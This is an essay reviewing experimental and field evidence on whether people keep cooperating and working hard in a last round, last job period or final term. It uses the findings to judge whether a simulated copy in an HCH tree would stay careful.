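By the late rounds of a game, people have learned how their partners behave, so comparing late rounds with early ones cannot fully isolate the effect of a known end. Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2024), in *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, compared groups that had reached the same round but expected different endings. They put 180 American students into groups of four and gave each student five tokens per round. Each token earned a dollar for a student who kept it, or 50 cents for each of the four group members if the student put it into a common pot.

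Some groups knew they would play six rounds, and others knew they would play eleven. In the remaining groups, the experimenters rolled a die after every round and stopped the game if it showed a six, which gives an average length of six rounds. Contributions did not differ significantly among the three conditions during the first five rounds. In round six, students who knew it was their last round gave 1.08 tokens on average. Those who knew they had five more rounds to play gave 2.07, and those whose game length depended on the die gave 2.20.

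Knowing that the round was the last cut contributions by about half. This is some of the clearest evidence for premise 1, because the groups differed only in what they expected to come next. The students still gave away about a fifth of their tokens in that round, although each token given cost them 50 cents and could not bring anything back later. In the last of the eleven rounds, contributions were about a tenth.

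Earlier public-goods experiments had consistent results for the end of the game but mixed results for the game as a whole. Tan and Wei (2014) compared games of exactly ten rounds with games that had a 90 percent chance of continuing after each round. According to Anderson and colleagues, contributions in that study dropped steeply towards the end only when the end was fixed, and average contributions over all rounds did not differ significantly. Lugovskyy and colleagues (2017) also found no significant overall difference, although their four-person groups contributed more under a random ending.

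Results for the prisoner's dilemma conflict in a similar way. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the shadow of the future* (2002 working paper, published in 2005) compared games of one, two or four rounds with games that ended at random but had the same expected lengths. People cooperated less in the fixed-length games, in the first round as well as the last. Normann and Wallace (2012) found no significant difference in cooperation between known, unknown and random endings.

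A design difference that Bigoni and colleagues describe probably explains much of this. In Dal Bó's fixed-length games, the end was close from the first round. Normann and Wallace had everyone play 22 rounds before the different endings took effect, and by then most pairs would have settled into a pattern. Dal Bó and Fréchette later surveyed such experiments and concluded that random endings generally increase cooperation, and that this effect grows as people gain experience.

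However, Bigoni and colleagues found an exception in their 20-second games, where players cooperated 63 percent of the time when the length was fixed and 52 percent when it was random. Some random-length games ended within a few seconds, so defectors often gained without their partners having time to respond, and players were slower to learn that cooperation was profitable. Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer (2021), in *Match length realization and cooperation in indefinitely repeated games*, likewise found that the length of people's early games substantially affected how much they cooperated in later ones.

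People also try to guess when a random ending will come. In the die-rolling groups, average contributions dipped to 1.83 tokens in round five, just before the average game length, and recovered in the groups that played on. *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment with computer opponents, found that some people defected after a period of cooperation, perhaps because they thought the game was about to end.

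Players can also cooperate for longer when they know that the game has a fixed end but don't know exactly what their partner knows about it. Suppose an experimenter tells one player the true number of rounds and the other a number five lower, and neither can tell which number they have. In an experiment of this kind, many players continued to cooperate beyond the number of rounds they had been told.

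In *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments* (Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues, 2019), 384 participants knew only that a game would last between 7 and 17 rounds, and each could ask for the exact number. On average, 22 percent preferred not to know. Cooperation fell from 38 percent in the second-to-last round to 14 percent in the last when both players knew the length, but only from 33 to 30 percent when neither did.

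Uninformed pairs cooperated more than informed pairs at first but somewhat less after round four, perhaps because any round from the seventh onward could be the last. Both groups earned about the same overall. Few pairs were uninformed, and people who choose not to know may already be more trusting, so these comparisons are less reliable than those from experiments that assign the ending. In pairs where only one player knew the length, that player was significantly more likely than the other to defect in the last round.

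## Cooperation that needs a future and cooperation that does not

A fall in cooperation in the last round does not by itself show why people stopped cooperating. Suppose Bob cooperates with Ann for nine rounds and defects in the tenth and last. He may be selfish, with nothing left to gain from her goodwill. Or he may be a conditional cooperator, who would cooperate again if he expected Ann to, but who expects her to defect and doesn't want to lose money by cooperating alone. His ten choices are the same in both cases, so it is impossible to tell his motive from an ordinary repeated game.

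Only the first explanation suggests that the copy would stop trying, since nobody has given it a reason to expect betrayal. So drops in cooperation in the last round support premise 1, that people are careful and honest largely because of future dealings, only to the extent that selfish players cause those drops.

### Asking for both choices in advance

Reuben and Suetens (2012), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, separated the two explanations by having people decide before they knew whether a round was the last. At Tilburg University in the Netherlands, 180 participants played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, in which one player moved first and the other responded. After each round the game had a 60 percent chance of continuing. Each player earned 22 points if both cooperated and 15 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 33 and the cooperator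 10.

With these payoffs, two players who know each other to be selfish can sustain cooperation only if the chance of continuing is at least 11/18, or 61 percent. Reuben and Suetens deliberately set the chance just below that. A selfish player therefore had a reason to cooperate only if he thought some of the others were genuine reciprocators, as in the 1982 reputation model.

In the main version, played by 60 participants, first movers stated two choices in every round, one in case the round was the last and one in case it was not. Second movers stated four, because they also answered each possible first move. The players learned whether the game was over only after stating their choices. A second mover who defects in the last round after her partner has cooperated cannot be acting out of fear that the partner will defect, so her choice reveals her motive. The other 120 participants learned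 before each round whether it was the last. They cooperated at similar rates, which suggests that stating choices in advance did not change what people did.

Counting both roles, players in the main version cooperated 48 percent of the time when the game would continue and 15 percent of the time when it would not. The second movers' strategies were these:

| Strategy | First mover cooperates, game continues | First mover cooperates, last round | First mover defects | Share of strategies |
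|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defection | defect | defect | defect | 44% |
| Reputation building | cooperate | defect | defect | 33% |
| Strong reciprocity | cooperate | cooperate | defect | 6% |
| Unconditional cooperation | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | just under 5% |
| All others | | | | 13% |

When the first mover cooperated, 48 percent of second movers cooperated in return while the game continued, and 21 percent did so in the last round. About seven in ten of the strategies that returned cooperation in a continuing round did not do so in the last round. This substantially supports premise 1. The support might have been stronger with practice, because people played the game only once and could not learn the benefits of building a reputation.

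The small shares are much less certain than the large ones, because only 30 people were second movers and 6 percent is about two of them. Defecting while the game continued and returning cooperation only in the last round was as common as strong reciprocity, although this strategy has no obvious purpose.

The stated choices also allow the end-game effect to be broken down. Cooperation fell by 32.9 percentage points in the actual pairings. First movers who expected second movers to defect account for 18.6 points of this drop, and second movers who had been cooperating strategically account for 13.6. Second movers who were responding to first movers' defections account for only 0.8 points.

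The first movers' pessimism was justified. Given what second movers had decided, a first mover could expect about 12.5 points from cooperating in the last round and 16 from defecting. But these choices reveal little about the first movers' motives, because a selfish person and a conditional cooperator would both defect if they expected the other player to. More than half of the end-game effect therefore cannot be used to predict how a copy would behave. The copy is more like a second mover, since it responds to someone and doesn't have to guess that person's next move, although asking a question is less of a favour than cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma.

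### Favours in the last round

Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2011), in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, looked for the same distinction in a game about favours. In each round a computer offered two players a pair of payoffs, such as 70 for one and −30 for the other. If both accepted, they got those amounts, and if either refused, both got nothing. The two payoffs always added up to zero or more, so two players who took turns accepting small losses would both come out ahead in the long run. The 132 participants, all students at New York University, each played ten games. Each game lasted at least six rounds and from then on had an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round.

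Some students learned when the last round of a game had come. The table gives the percentage of losing offers that players accepted.

| Partners | Last round announced? | Earlier rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| New partner each game | yes | 19.4 | 11.2 |
| New partner each game | no | 15.4 | 15.9 |
| Same partner for all ten games | yes | 22.5 | 24.1 |
| Same partner for all ten games | no | 19.7 | 23.9 |

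Announcing the last round reduced favours only when the two players were about to part. Players who kept the same partner usually had another game to come, and they were as generous in an announced last round as before it. This suggests that people respond to losing the relationship and not merely to hearing the word "last".

Favours fell by less than half even among players who were about to part, whereas seven in ten Tilburg strategies withdrew cooperation. Most of the favours were small. On average, players who changed partners refused to lose more than about 10 to 13 points, out of a possible 100. People may keep doing small favours after they have stopped doing large ones, which would be encouraging for a copy whose only sacrifice is some effort.

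For 98 of the 132 students, only their own payoff significantly affected which offers they accepted. Another 26 also took their partner's payoff into account. A partner's past kindness directly affected hardly anyone, but in one of the groups where students kept the same partner, those whose partners had been kinder in the first five games tended to accept larger losses in the last five. In the version published in 2014, Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter still attribute most sacrifices to forward-looking self-interest, but add that past kindness matters in "a more subtle way".

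### Partners, strangers and a surprise restart

A last round differs from a one-shot game in that the players share a past. An experimenter can measure the effect of that past by comparing players who have been together for nine rounds with equally practiced players who meet new people every round.

In *Why Free Ride?*, Andreoni (1988) had 70 students at the University of Michigan play ten rounds in groups of five. Each student had 50 tokens per round. A token was worth one cent to a student who kept it, or half a cent to each of the five members if the student put it into a common pot. Thirty students, called partners, stayed in the same group throughout. A computer reshuffled the other 40, called strangers, after every round.

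| | Tokens given, round 1 | Tokens given, round 10 | Gave nothing, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | 24.1 | 5.8 | 70% |
| Strangers | 25.4 | 12.2 | 42.5% |

Strangers gave more than partners in all ten rounds, and twice as much in round ten, when neither group had anything to gain by giving. If people gave for strategic reasons, partners should have given more than strangers until near the end, and both groups should have given nothing in round ten. The nine partners who still gave in that round were quite generous, at 19.4 tokens each. Five of them had given nothing in some earlier round, so they probably understood that keeping the tokens paid better.

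After round ten, Andreoni told half of the students that they had finished early and would play another ten rounds, though he stopped them after three. The partners went back to giving only 0.2 tokens less than in round one. The strangers' giving rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5, but fell to 5.3 by the third extra round. Some of the partners' recovery may have been strategic, since the prospect of ten more rounds gave selfish members a new reason to encourage the others to give. But this motive cannot explain why partners gave less than strangers in round ten.

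The difference between partners and strangers is less certain than it looks. Andreoni's test of how many students gave nothing treats all 700 choices as independent, but each student made ten choices and group members reacted to one another. There were only six groups of partners. Reuben and Suetens list later public-goods experiments by Croson (1996) and by Keser and van Winden (2000) in which partners gave more than strangers, as well as similar results from games about trust, bribery and wages.

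Those results cover whole games, however, and for most of a game partners still have rounds left to play together. Only the end of the game shows how a last round compares with a single meeting. At the end, partners were no more cooperative than strangers in Andreoni and Miller's prisoner's dilemma, and less cooperative than strangers in Andreoni's public-goods game.

### How often people cooperate in a single meeting

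Cooperation rates are usually much higher in single meetings than in last rounds. Sally (1995) combined 37 studies of social dilemmas and found an average cooperation rate of 47 percent. In the last round, Reuben and Suetens's players cooperated 15 percent of the time, and experienced players in the experiment by Embrey and colleagues cooperated 3 or 4 percent of the time. But the experiments Sally combined had very different payoffs and procedures, and their cooperation rates ranged from 5 to 97 percent, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular game.

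The payoffs that best explain cooperation also differ between one-shot and finitely repeated games. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) pooled 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. Risk here is what a player loses by cooperating alone, and temptation is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. Risk best explained differences in cooperation among one-shot games, while temptation best explained them among finitely repeated games. Mengel adds in a summary on an LSE blog that cooperation is high in one-shot games when risk is low, and that this effect does not weaken with experience.

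People who defect in a single meeting thus seem to be protecting themselves more than trying to take advantage of others. The copy has little need to protect itself, because nobody can leave it much worse off by exploiting its careful answer. The low-risk games are therefore the better comparison.

### Why the last round might be worse than a single meeting

One possible reason is that players reach the last round already disappointed. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments*, studied how this happens with 140 students in Zurich. In a game they played only once, each student stated how many of 20 tokens they would put into a common pot for each average amount the other three members of their group might give. Fifty-five percent were conditional cooperators, who gave more if the others gave more, and 23 percent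 gave nothing whatever the others did.

The same students also played ten rounds in groups that changed every time. Contributions declined in all six sessions. Fischbacher and Gächter attribute the decline to conditional cooperators, most of whom give slightly less than they think the others will. Suppose everyone gives 80 percent of what the others gave in the previous round. If they start at 10 tokens, they will give 8 in the second round and about 1.3 in the tenth. Cooperation almost disappears in this example even though nobody is selfish or thinks about the end.

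Cooperation can decline in a similar way in long relationships outside the laboratory. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. Each group, usually five people, was jointly responsible for a loan, and if the group failed to repay it in full, no member could borrow again. Groups paid a smaller share of what they owed as a loan went on. When they started a new loan, and staff reminded them of their duties, the share rose by about 4 percentage points on average and then fell again, faster with each new loan.

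This decline is hard to explain as an end-game effect, because making the last payments on a loan secured the next one. It appeared even among groups that borrowed again. In interviews, borrowers spoke of being "relaxed" or "tired of paying". If tiredness and disappointment explain part of the fall in late rounds, that part is not evidence of how people behave when no future interaction remains. A copy that has just started work should be neither tired nor disappointed.

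Disappointment could also explain why Andreoni's partners gave less than his strangers. Andreoni suggests that partners would lower their expectations faster after seeing their group give little, because they will be with the same people in the next round, while strangers will soon be with others. He also suggests that groups may be trying to establish a norm by punishing members who give too little, and that after a restart they try again at the highest level of giving they had reached.

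A good history may also tempt people to defect, since betraying a reliable partner was more profitable in Selten and Stoecker's game. Mengel's finding that temptation matters most in finitely repeated games fits this idea. In Tilburg, however, 31 percent of first movers cooperated in the last round if the second mover had cooperated in the previous one, compared with 17 percent if the second mover had defected. The difference was not statistically significant, but there is no sign in it that people exploited partners who had treated them well.

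People may also value a partner's kindness less when it has an obvious strategic motive. Johnsen and Kvaløy (2014), in *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?*, had people play a trust game twice with the same partner. Some knew from the start that there would be a second game, and others were surprised by it. People expected partners who knew about the second game to be kind for strategic reasons. Someone who sees nine rounds of cooperation as strategic may feel no obligation to reciprocate in the tenth.

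### Habits from ordinary life

People may also cooperate in a single meeting out of habit. Outside the laboratory they usually meet the same people again, and someone who has learned that treating others well benefits them may not stop to check whether it will this time. Cabral and colleagues mention this as a reason to be careful about interpreting laboratory behavior as kindness. A copy would have the original's habits, so it might keep working carefully for a while even if it had no reason to.

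But a habit can depend on the prospect of future interaction. In Tilburg, second movers gained nothing from reputation building, which earned them 48.0 points on average, compared with 48.1 for unconditional defection. Reuben and Suetens (2018), in *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, then designed a game in which reputation building could never be the best choice. In pairs, 142 students at Northwestern University played one round and had a 50 percent chance of a second. If the first mover cooperated in the first round, a second mover could expect at most 62 points from cooperating and planning to defect later, but at least 62.5 from defecting from the start.

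The students played this game once and then 15 more times with changing partners. In the last five games, 19 percent of second movers' strategies still returned cooperation in the first round and defected in the second. When Reuben and Suetens lowered the reward for mutual cooperation, so that using this strategy meant giving up at least 7.5 points, its share was only 6 percent. In both versions, another 14 percent always returned cooperation.

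These results make it more likely that many people cooperate by habit while a relationship lasts, without calculating its value each time. A copy with this habit might become careless when it learned of its deletion, without ever working out that care no longer benefited it. A copy that behaved like the 14 percent who always returned cooperation would be more likely to stay careful, since those people did so even when the game was ending or the reward was lower.

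Some evidence also counts against habit as the main explanation for kindness in single meetings. If people cooperate out of habit and are selfish underneath, they should cooperate less when they have time to think. The opposite theory is that people's first impulse is selfish and they cooperate by controlling it. Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021) examined both theories in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions and weak social heuristics*. They concluded that cooperative habits are weak and that strong reciprocity is the better explanation. This would be good news for the copy, which has time to think about its position.

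### How much of it is confusion

Another explanation is that people cooperate in one-shot games because they do not understand them. In a public-goods game the most profitable choice is to give nothing, so any mistake means giving something, which looks like generosity. Unlike players in a single game, those in the last round of a repeated game have had time to notice that giving costs them money.

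Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, tried to measure this with 120 students, who played ten rounds in groups of five that changed every round. A third of them were paid what they earned in the game. Another third were paid by their rank in the group, from 95 cents for the highest earner to 65 cents for the lowest. Giving to the pot helped the other four more than the giver, so it could only lower a student's rank. The total prize money was fixed, so the group could gain nothing by cooperating. Students who gave under these rules had probably misunderstood them. The remaining third learned their rank but were still paid what they earned in the game.

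| Condition | Gave something, round 1 | Gave something, round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary earnings | 80% | 55% |
| Ordinary earnings, rank shown | 90% | 35% |
| Payment by rank | 65% | 7.5% |

In the first round, confusion could account for most of the giving, since nearly two-thirds of the students paid by rank gave even though it made no sense for them to do so. By the tenth round, only three of those 40 students still gave. Over the whole game, Andreoni attributes between 43 and 67 percent of the decisions to give to kindness, and the rest to confusion. Confusion had mostly gone by the fifth round, but giving under the ordinary rules kept falling, which he attributes to "frustrated attempts at kindness".

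People in a one-shot game have had as little practice as students in round one. Misunderstanding that practice would remove therefore probably explains some of the difference between the 47 percent who cooperate in single meetings and the few who cooperate in last rounds. The effect may be smaller in a prisoner's dilemma, where players choose between two options and can see all four possible results.

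Other researchers think that confusion explains much more. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports that most participants misjudged the payoffs when asked directly, and that most also showed confusion when they played with computers, where no other person could benefit from their contributions. Contributions fell most when participants could see their own earnings, whether or not they could also see what others gave. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, people learned to give less even in groups with computerised players that chose at random, so disappointment with other people's selfishness cannot explain that decline.

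This is a serious challenge to the figure of 55 percent conditional cooperators. But Fischbacher and Gächter did not start until every student had correctly answered ten questions about the rules and payoffs. It is hard to believe that more than half of these students still misunderstood the game, though some may have answered correctly without seeing what the rules implied. Andreoni's restart is also evidence against the idea that learning alone explains the decline, because partners who had discovered that giving nothing paid best began giving again.

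Learning from one's own earnings also seems to explain less in games between two people. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* points out that a player in a pair has far more influence over the other's behavior than a member of a large group does over the others', and casts doubt on whether such selfish learning fully explains how people adapt in two-player games.

Some people cooperate in these games because they misread the table of payoffs. Their cooperation gives no reason to expect careful work from a copy, which has no such table to misread. The early rounds, and the high rates of cooperation in single meetings, are therefore less reassuring than they seem. The late rounds are better evidence of goodwill. In Andreoni's 1995 experiment, some students were paid by their rank and others only saw it. The gap in giving between the two groups in round ten implies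 that at least a quarter understood the game and gave anyway, to people they had no reason to expect to meet again.

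## Effort in the last period of a job or term of office

A copy in the HCH tree is in effect doing a short job. Whoever asked the question wants careful work, cannot easily see how much care the copy took, and will get nothing further from it. Economists study such jobs with the gift-exchange game, in which a firm offers a wage and a worker then chooses an effort level that no contract enforces. In Reuben and Suetens's experiment, fear of the other side's next move explained more than half of the end-game effect. That fear cannot explain a worker's low effort in the last round of a gift-exchange game, because the worker moves second and already has the wage.

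### Gift exchange over ten rounds

Gächter and Falk (2002), in *Reputation and reciprocity*, had 116 students in Vienna play ten rounds of this game. The firm offered a wage between 20 and 120 points, and the worker chose an effort level between 0.1 and 1. An effort of 0.1 cost the worker nothing, 0.5 cost 6 points and 1 cost 18. The worker earned the wage minus 20 points, minus the cost of effort. The firm earned the difference between 120 and the wage, multiplied by the effort level. At a wage of 60, raising effort from 0.1 to 1 increased the firm's earnings from 6 points to 60 and cut the worker's from 40 to 22. A selfish worker would choose 0.1 at any wage, and a firm that expected this would offer no more than 21.

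Sixty of the students met a new partner in every round, and the other 56 kept the same partner for all ten rounds. Firms offered similar wages in both groups. Effort averaged 0.41 among workers who changed partners and 0.47 among those who kept the same one. For every extra 10 points of wage, effort rose by about 0.07 in the first group and about 0.11 in the second. Workers therefore put in more effort for the same pay when they expected to meet the firm again.

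In round ten, effort in the pairs that stayed together dropped sharply, but only to about the level of workers who changed partners. Wages did not fall significantly. In Andreoni's public-goods game, by contrast, partners ended up giving half as much as strangers, probably because their groups had disappointed them. Workers in Vienna who had just received a decent wage had less reason to be disappointed.

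Of the 25 workers who accepted a wage in round ten, 11 chose the minimum effort of 0.1 and the other 14 chose 0.64 on average. Four of the 11 had chosen more than the minimum in every earlier round.

Gächter and Falk classify 48 percent of the 25 workers as genuine reciprocators, whose effort closely followed their wages and stayed above the minimum in the last round. Another 20 percent were reputation builders, who imitated reciprocity by following wages just as closely but chose the minimum in the last round. A further 24 percent also chose the minimum in the last round, but their effort had not followed wages as closely before. The share of reciprocators may be somewhat too low, because it excludes any reciprocal worker who chose the minimum effort of 0.1 in response to a low final wage. The share was 53 percent among workers who changed partners and so had no reason to imitate reciprocity.

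This split matters more for HCH than the average does, because all the copies in a tree resemble one original, who may be like the 14 or the 11.

Some of the lasting pairs broke up after round ten, and the students played ten more rounds with new partners. Average effort rose to 0.52 and again fell suddenly in the last round. The collapse did not move to an earlier round, as it had among Selten and Stoecker's students. This may be partly because firms and workers could raise wages and effort in small steps, which Gächter and Falk call "piecemeal trust", whereas a player in a prisoner's dilemma can only cooperate or defect.

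The original in HCH has spent a lifetime working under incentives. The Vienna results give no sign that such incentives wear away other motives, because after nine rounds of them people worked about as hard as those who had never had them. Other kinds of incentive seem to do more harm. Gächter and Falk describe an experiment from 2000 in which firms threatened to cut a worker's pay if they detected shirking, and workers almost stopped responding to generous wages. *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation*, a later analysis of gift-exchange experiments, attributes such effects mostly to firms paying less when they rely on explicit incentives, since workers' response to a given wage changed little.

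### Labour markets with fifteen periods

In *Competition and Relational Contracts*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2011) let firms and workers choose each other, unlike in Vienna, where workers could not leave a firm and firms could not dismiss them. Students in Zurich traded for 15 periods in markets of 17 people. Each firm offered a wage and requested an effort level from 1 to 10, but a worker who accepted could choose any level.

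In one version, everybody kept the same identification number, so a firm could make a private offer to a worker who had done well for it. In the other, the numbers changed every period, so nobody could recognise anybody. Some markets had ten firms and seven workers. Others, from an earlier experiment reported in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2004), had seven firms and ten workers, so at least three workers were always unemployed.

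| Market | Identification numbers | Average wage | Average effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| More firms than workers | fixed | 54 | 6.7 |
| More firms than workers | new every period | 42 | 4.9 |
| More workers than firms | fixed | 40 | 6.9 |
| More workers than firms | new every period | 24 | 3.3 |

Firms that could recognise their workers rewarded them for effort. Where firms outnumbered workers, a worker whose effort had been below 5 had a less than 10 percent chance of a new offer from the same firm above the market wage, compared with 90 percent for a worker whose effort had been 10. Everyone knew that this reward would disappear in period 15.

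In an earlier version of *Competition and Relational Contracts*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2008) report that when participants had fixed ID numbers, average effort rose from about 6 to about 8 and then fell to about 5 at the end. The fall began sooner and went further where firms outnumbered workers. In those markets, effort stayed roughly level when ID numbers changed every period. Tiredness or boredom is therefore an unlikely cause of the fall, since both groups worked through the same 15 periods.

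Where firms outnumbered workers, final effort was again close to the level among people who could not recognise each other. In the markets with unemployment, it stayed well above that level, at about 5 compared with 3.3. Higher pay could explain the difference, because workers with fixed numbers earned 16 points more on average, and among unrecognisable workers in the other market each additional point of wage was associated with about 0.13 more effort.

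The two experiments support premise 1, that care depends largely on future dealings, but also show its limits. Participants put in substantially more effort when they expected another round, but they still put in a good deal when they didn't. That remaining effort depended on a generous wage, and the copy is not paid.

### Pay that arrives after the work

Research on effort at the end of a job usually starts from a 1984 model by Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz, in which workers make an effort because they would lose a good job if the firm caught them shirking. Chen and Zoega (2015), in *A non-perpetual shirking model*, gave this model an end date and found that effort falls as workers approach it.

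Suppose a job is worth 1,000 a month more to a worker than anything else she could find. Working properly is as unpleasant to her as losing 300 a month, and each month the firm has a 1 in 10 chance of catching and dismissing a shirker. If she shirks this month, she avoids that effort but faces an expected loss of 100 for each month still to come. She will therefore work when more than three months remain and shirk when fewer do. To keep her working with one month to go, the firm would have to make that last month worth 3,000 more than her alternatives. Chen and Zoega point out that this gives firms a reason to raise wages faster than productivity.

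In the last month, the threat of dismissal does not deter her from shirking. The firm needs to offer a payment after she leaves, which she will lose if it catches her shirking. With the same numbers, 3,000 would again be enough. Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed such an arrangement for law enforcers in 1974, as a bond that an honest officer would get back at retirement. In 1979 Edward Lazear applied the idea to whole careers. Firms pay young workers less than they produce and older workers more, so that a worker always has something to lose. Pensions can serve the same purpose. But a bond only motivates someone who will be there to collect it, or who cares about the person who will.

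Disapproval can work in a similar way, because the penalty need not shrink as the end approaches. *Life-Cycle, Effort and Academic Deadwood* (Chen and Zoega, 2010) models a professor's decision whether to give up research, which takes effort but brings performance pay. A professor who stops faces the scorn of colleagues once. In one set of benchmark values, research takes 1 unit of effort a year, scorn is as bad as 0.2 units of effort, and the professor discounts the future at 10 percent a year. Stopping ten years before retirement then saves effort worth 6.3 units, and stopping one year before saves 0.95. Stopping ten weeks before saves only 0.19, which is not enough to outweigh the scorn. A professor still doing research by then will continue until retirement, even without performance pay.

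The copy saves even less by being careless. Its colleagues cannot scorn it afterwards, but if the original would feel even slightly uncomfortable handing in bad work, the copy might feel that discomfort while writing its answer, and that could be enough to keep it careful.

### When the employer's promises lose their value

The last period also changes the employer's incentives. In Fahn (2019), *Reciprocity in dynamic employment relationships*, a firm can motivate a worker by promising a bonus for good work, or by paying a generous wage in advance and relying on the worker's wish to reciprocate. No court enforces the bonus, and in the last period the firm would gain nothing by paying it once the work was done. The worker would therefore not believe the promise, so only the generous wage remains effective.

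One period earlier, the firm can credibly promise a limited bonus. If it breaks the promise, the worker stops reciprocating and the firm earns less in the last period. Suppose the firm would earn 100 in the last period if the worker reciprocates and 40 if the worker is resentful. It will pay a bonus of up to 60 to keep the worker's goodwill, ignoring that it values later profits slightly less. With more periods left, the firm has more to lose, so it can credibly promise a larger bonus.

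Effort in Fahn's model therefore stays at its highest level for most of a career and declines gradually near the end, as motivation depends increasingly on the generous wage. Fahn cites German survey evidence that fits this account. People who describe themselves as reciprocal make more effort, and the link is substantially stronger among workers close to retirement.

In this model a worker's effort falls because the firm's promises are worth less each year. The worker need not have changed character or been selfish all along. This may explain part of the fall in effort late in real careers, and that part would be poor evidence about a copy, because a copy was never working for a bonus.

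Fahn also questions the usual interpretation of the Zurich markets. Brown and colleagues suppose that selfish workers imitated fair ones until near the end. But many firms and workers separated in the first few periods, which is hard to explain if selfish workers were imitating successfully. Fahn suggests that selfish workers may have revealed themselves early and lost their positions, leaving mostly reciprocal workers in the long relationships. If so, some of the workers whose effort fell at the end were reciprocal.

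### Teachers who have earned their pension

Outside the laboratory, a fall in output near retirement is hard to interpret because it could reflect weaker incentives or weaker abilities. For example, Chen and Zoega cite a finding that economists publish less in leading journals as they grow older, which could have either cause. A pension rule can help separate the two because it can change a person's incentives on a particular date without changing their abilities.

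Bates and Johnston (2025), in *Do Pensions Enhance Teacher Effort and Selective Retention?*, used a pension rule in North Carolina, where most teachers qualify for a full pension after 30 years of service. In the year before they qualify, another year of work adds pension benefits worth about 70 percent of their salary, but afterwards another year adds only about 14 percent. A teacher who keeps working after qualifying in effect takes a pay cut of 56 percent of salary.

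Several theories predict that such a teacher will do less. Under Lazear's theory she no longer has a bond to lose, and under the gift-exchange theory she has less generosity to repay. Bates and Johnston also suggest that people who shirk make their workplace unpleasant, which matters less to someone who no longer has a strong reason to stay there.

Bates and Johnston measured each teacher's work by how far her pupils' test scores and behavior differed from what their earlier results and backgrounds would predict. They compared the same teacher before and after she qualified for her pension. Her measured effect on scores changed by 0.002 standard deviations in maths and −0.005 in reading, and neither change differed significantly from zero. The margins of error rule out a fall of more than about 0.011 in maths or 0.016 in reading. Teachers also took one day less of leave per year, out of an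 average of about 22. Bates and Johnston had reason to expect them to take more, because unused leave stopped counting towards the pension once they qualified.

This is good evidence that the prospect of a pension was not what kept these teachers working well. It is weaker evidence against premise 1, partly because the bond may never have been at risk. Public schools seldom dismiss anyone, and the annual layoff rate for teachers over 50 was 1.0 percent, compared with 2.3 percent in the private sector. The comparison also leaves out teachers who retired as soon as they qualified. If those who would have coasted left first, the ones who stayed would look unusually diligent. The teachers who stayed had also only reached the first year in which they could retire with a pension, which was not their last year of work.

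### Officials who cannot run again

A term limit removes an official's incentive more completely. In 1995, Timothy Besley and Anne Case compared American governors from 1950 to 1986 who could stand for re-election with those whom the law barred from standing again. A binding term limit affected taxes and spending, but only under Democratic governors. It is hard to say whether this is worse work, because a governor who no longer needs votes may neglect the public or may do what he always thought right.

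Brazil's federal government has audited how municipalities chosen by lottery spent federal money. In a 2011 paper, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used the audit reports to compare mayors in their first term, who could run again, with mayors in their second consecutive term, who could not. The first-term mayors misappropriated 27 percent less. The difference was larger where courts were less likely to punish corruption, which suggests that the threat of legal punishment also restrained mayors.

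The two groups of mayors differ in other ways. A second-term mayor has had four more years to learn how to steal without being caught, but he has also won an election that should have removed some of the worst offenders. The comparison could therefore be biased in either direction.

### Factories that are about to close

Several studies of factory closures, most of them Swedish, have found that productivity rises before the last day. An end-game drop in effort would seem likely in these cases, because the employer announces that every job will go, often many months ahead, and promotion and long service lose their value.

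In *Workers' Last Performance*, Bergman and Wigblad (1999) examined four plants that had closed or were under threat of closure. Productivity rose in all four, and Bergman and Wigblad could not attribute the increases to fear or anything else management did. As managers lost interest in preserving the established order, workers became more active and creative in organising production.

Magnus Hansson, a business economist at Örebro University, later studied ten closures between 2002 and 2007, including one in Australia and one in the United States. According to the Swedish Research Council's *Productivity rises when companies are facing closure* (2008), he found that in all ten, productivity fell when the company announced the decision, while people were angry, sad and worried, and rose once negotiations had ended and everyone knew the terms. In a separate set of four closures, where the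 companies had done less to ease the effects, productivity also rose in the final period before closure.

Several explanations are possible, with very different implications for the copy. If workers hoped that good results would save the plant, they did not believe they were in a last period. This may have happened in some of Bergman and Wigblad's plants, where the threat of closure was sometimes only latent. This explanation fits Hansson's sequence badly, because hope should have been strongest just after the announcement, when productivity fell, and weakest after the negotiations, when it rose. In his thesis, *On closedowns*, Hansson does give the threat a role, but he treats it as something that can either motivate or demotivate people.

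Severance pay fits the timing better, since the rise followed the settlement. If workers receive it only by staying to the last day, it resembles Lazear's bond. But such a payment rewards workers for staying, whether or not they work hard. In a survey of 129 workers at a closing Swedish plant, those who were satisfied with their severance package were less inclined to leave but felt fewer obligations towards the company. Severance may keep experienced workers at a plant without explaining how hard they work there.

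The researchers favour greater autonomy as the explanation. Hansson observed three of the plants closely and interviewed managers, union representatives and workers. As managers turned to other matters, employees reorganised their own work, made many small improvements, and in several cases became informal leaders. He contrasts this with ordinary downsizing, where nobody knows who will go and productivity tends to suffer. However, managers do not always withdraw. *Goal setting and plant closure* (Häsänen, Hellgren and Hansson, 2011) describes a 29-month closure throughout which management set high goals for productivity and efficiency.

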